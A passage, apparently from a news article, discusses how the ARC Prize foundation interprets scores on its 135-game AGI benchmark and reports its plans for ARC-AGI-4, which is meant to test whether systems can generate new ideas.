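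ARC Prize could reasonably count a low score as evidence against AGI without taking a high score as proof of it. A system that could not learn these games would lack an ability that people have. But the foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can learn, and 135 games on a grid are a very small sample of those skills. If the foundation always treats high scores this way, though, its benchmarks can only ever show that a system is not an AGI, and it will have to make them harder each time a system beats one.

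The foundation hopes to release the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. ARC-AGI-4 will test whether a system can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. ARC Prize also says in its post on Astra that it is looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.
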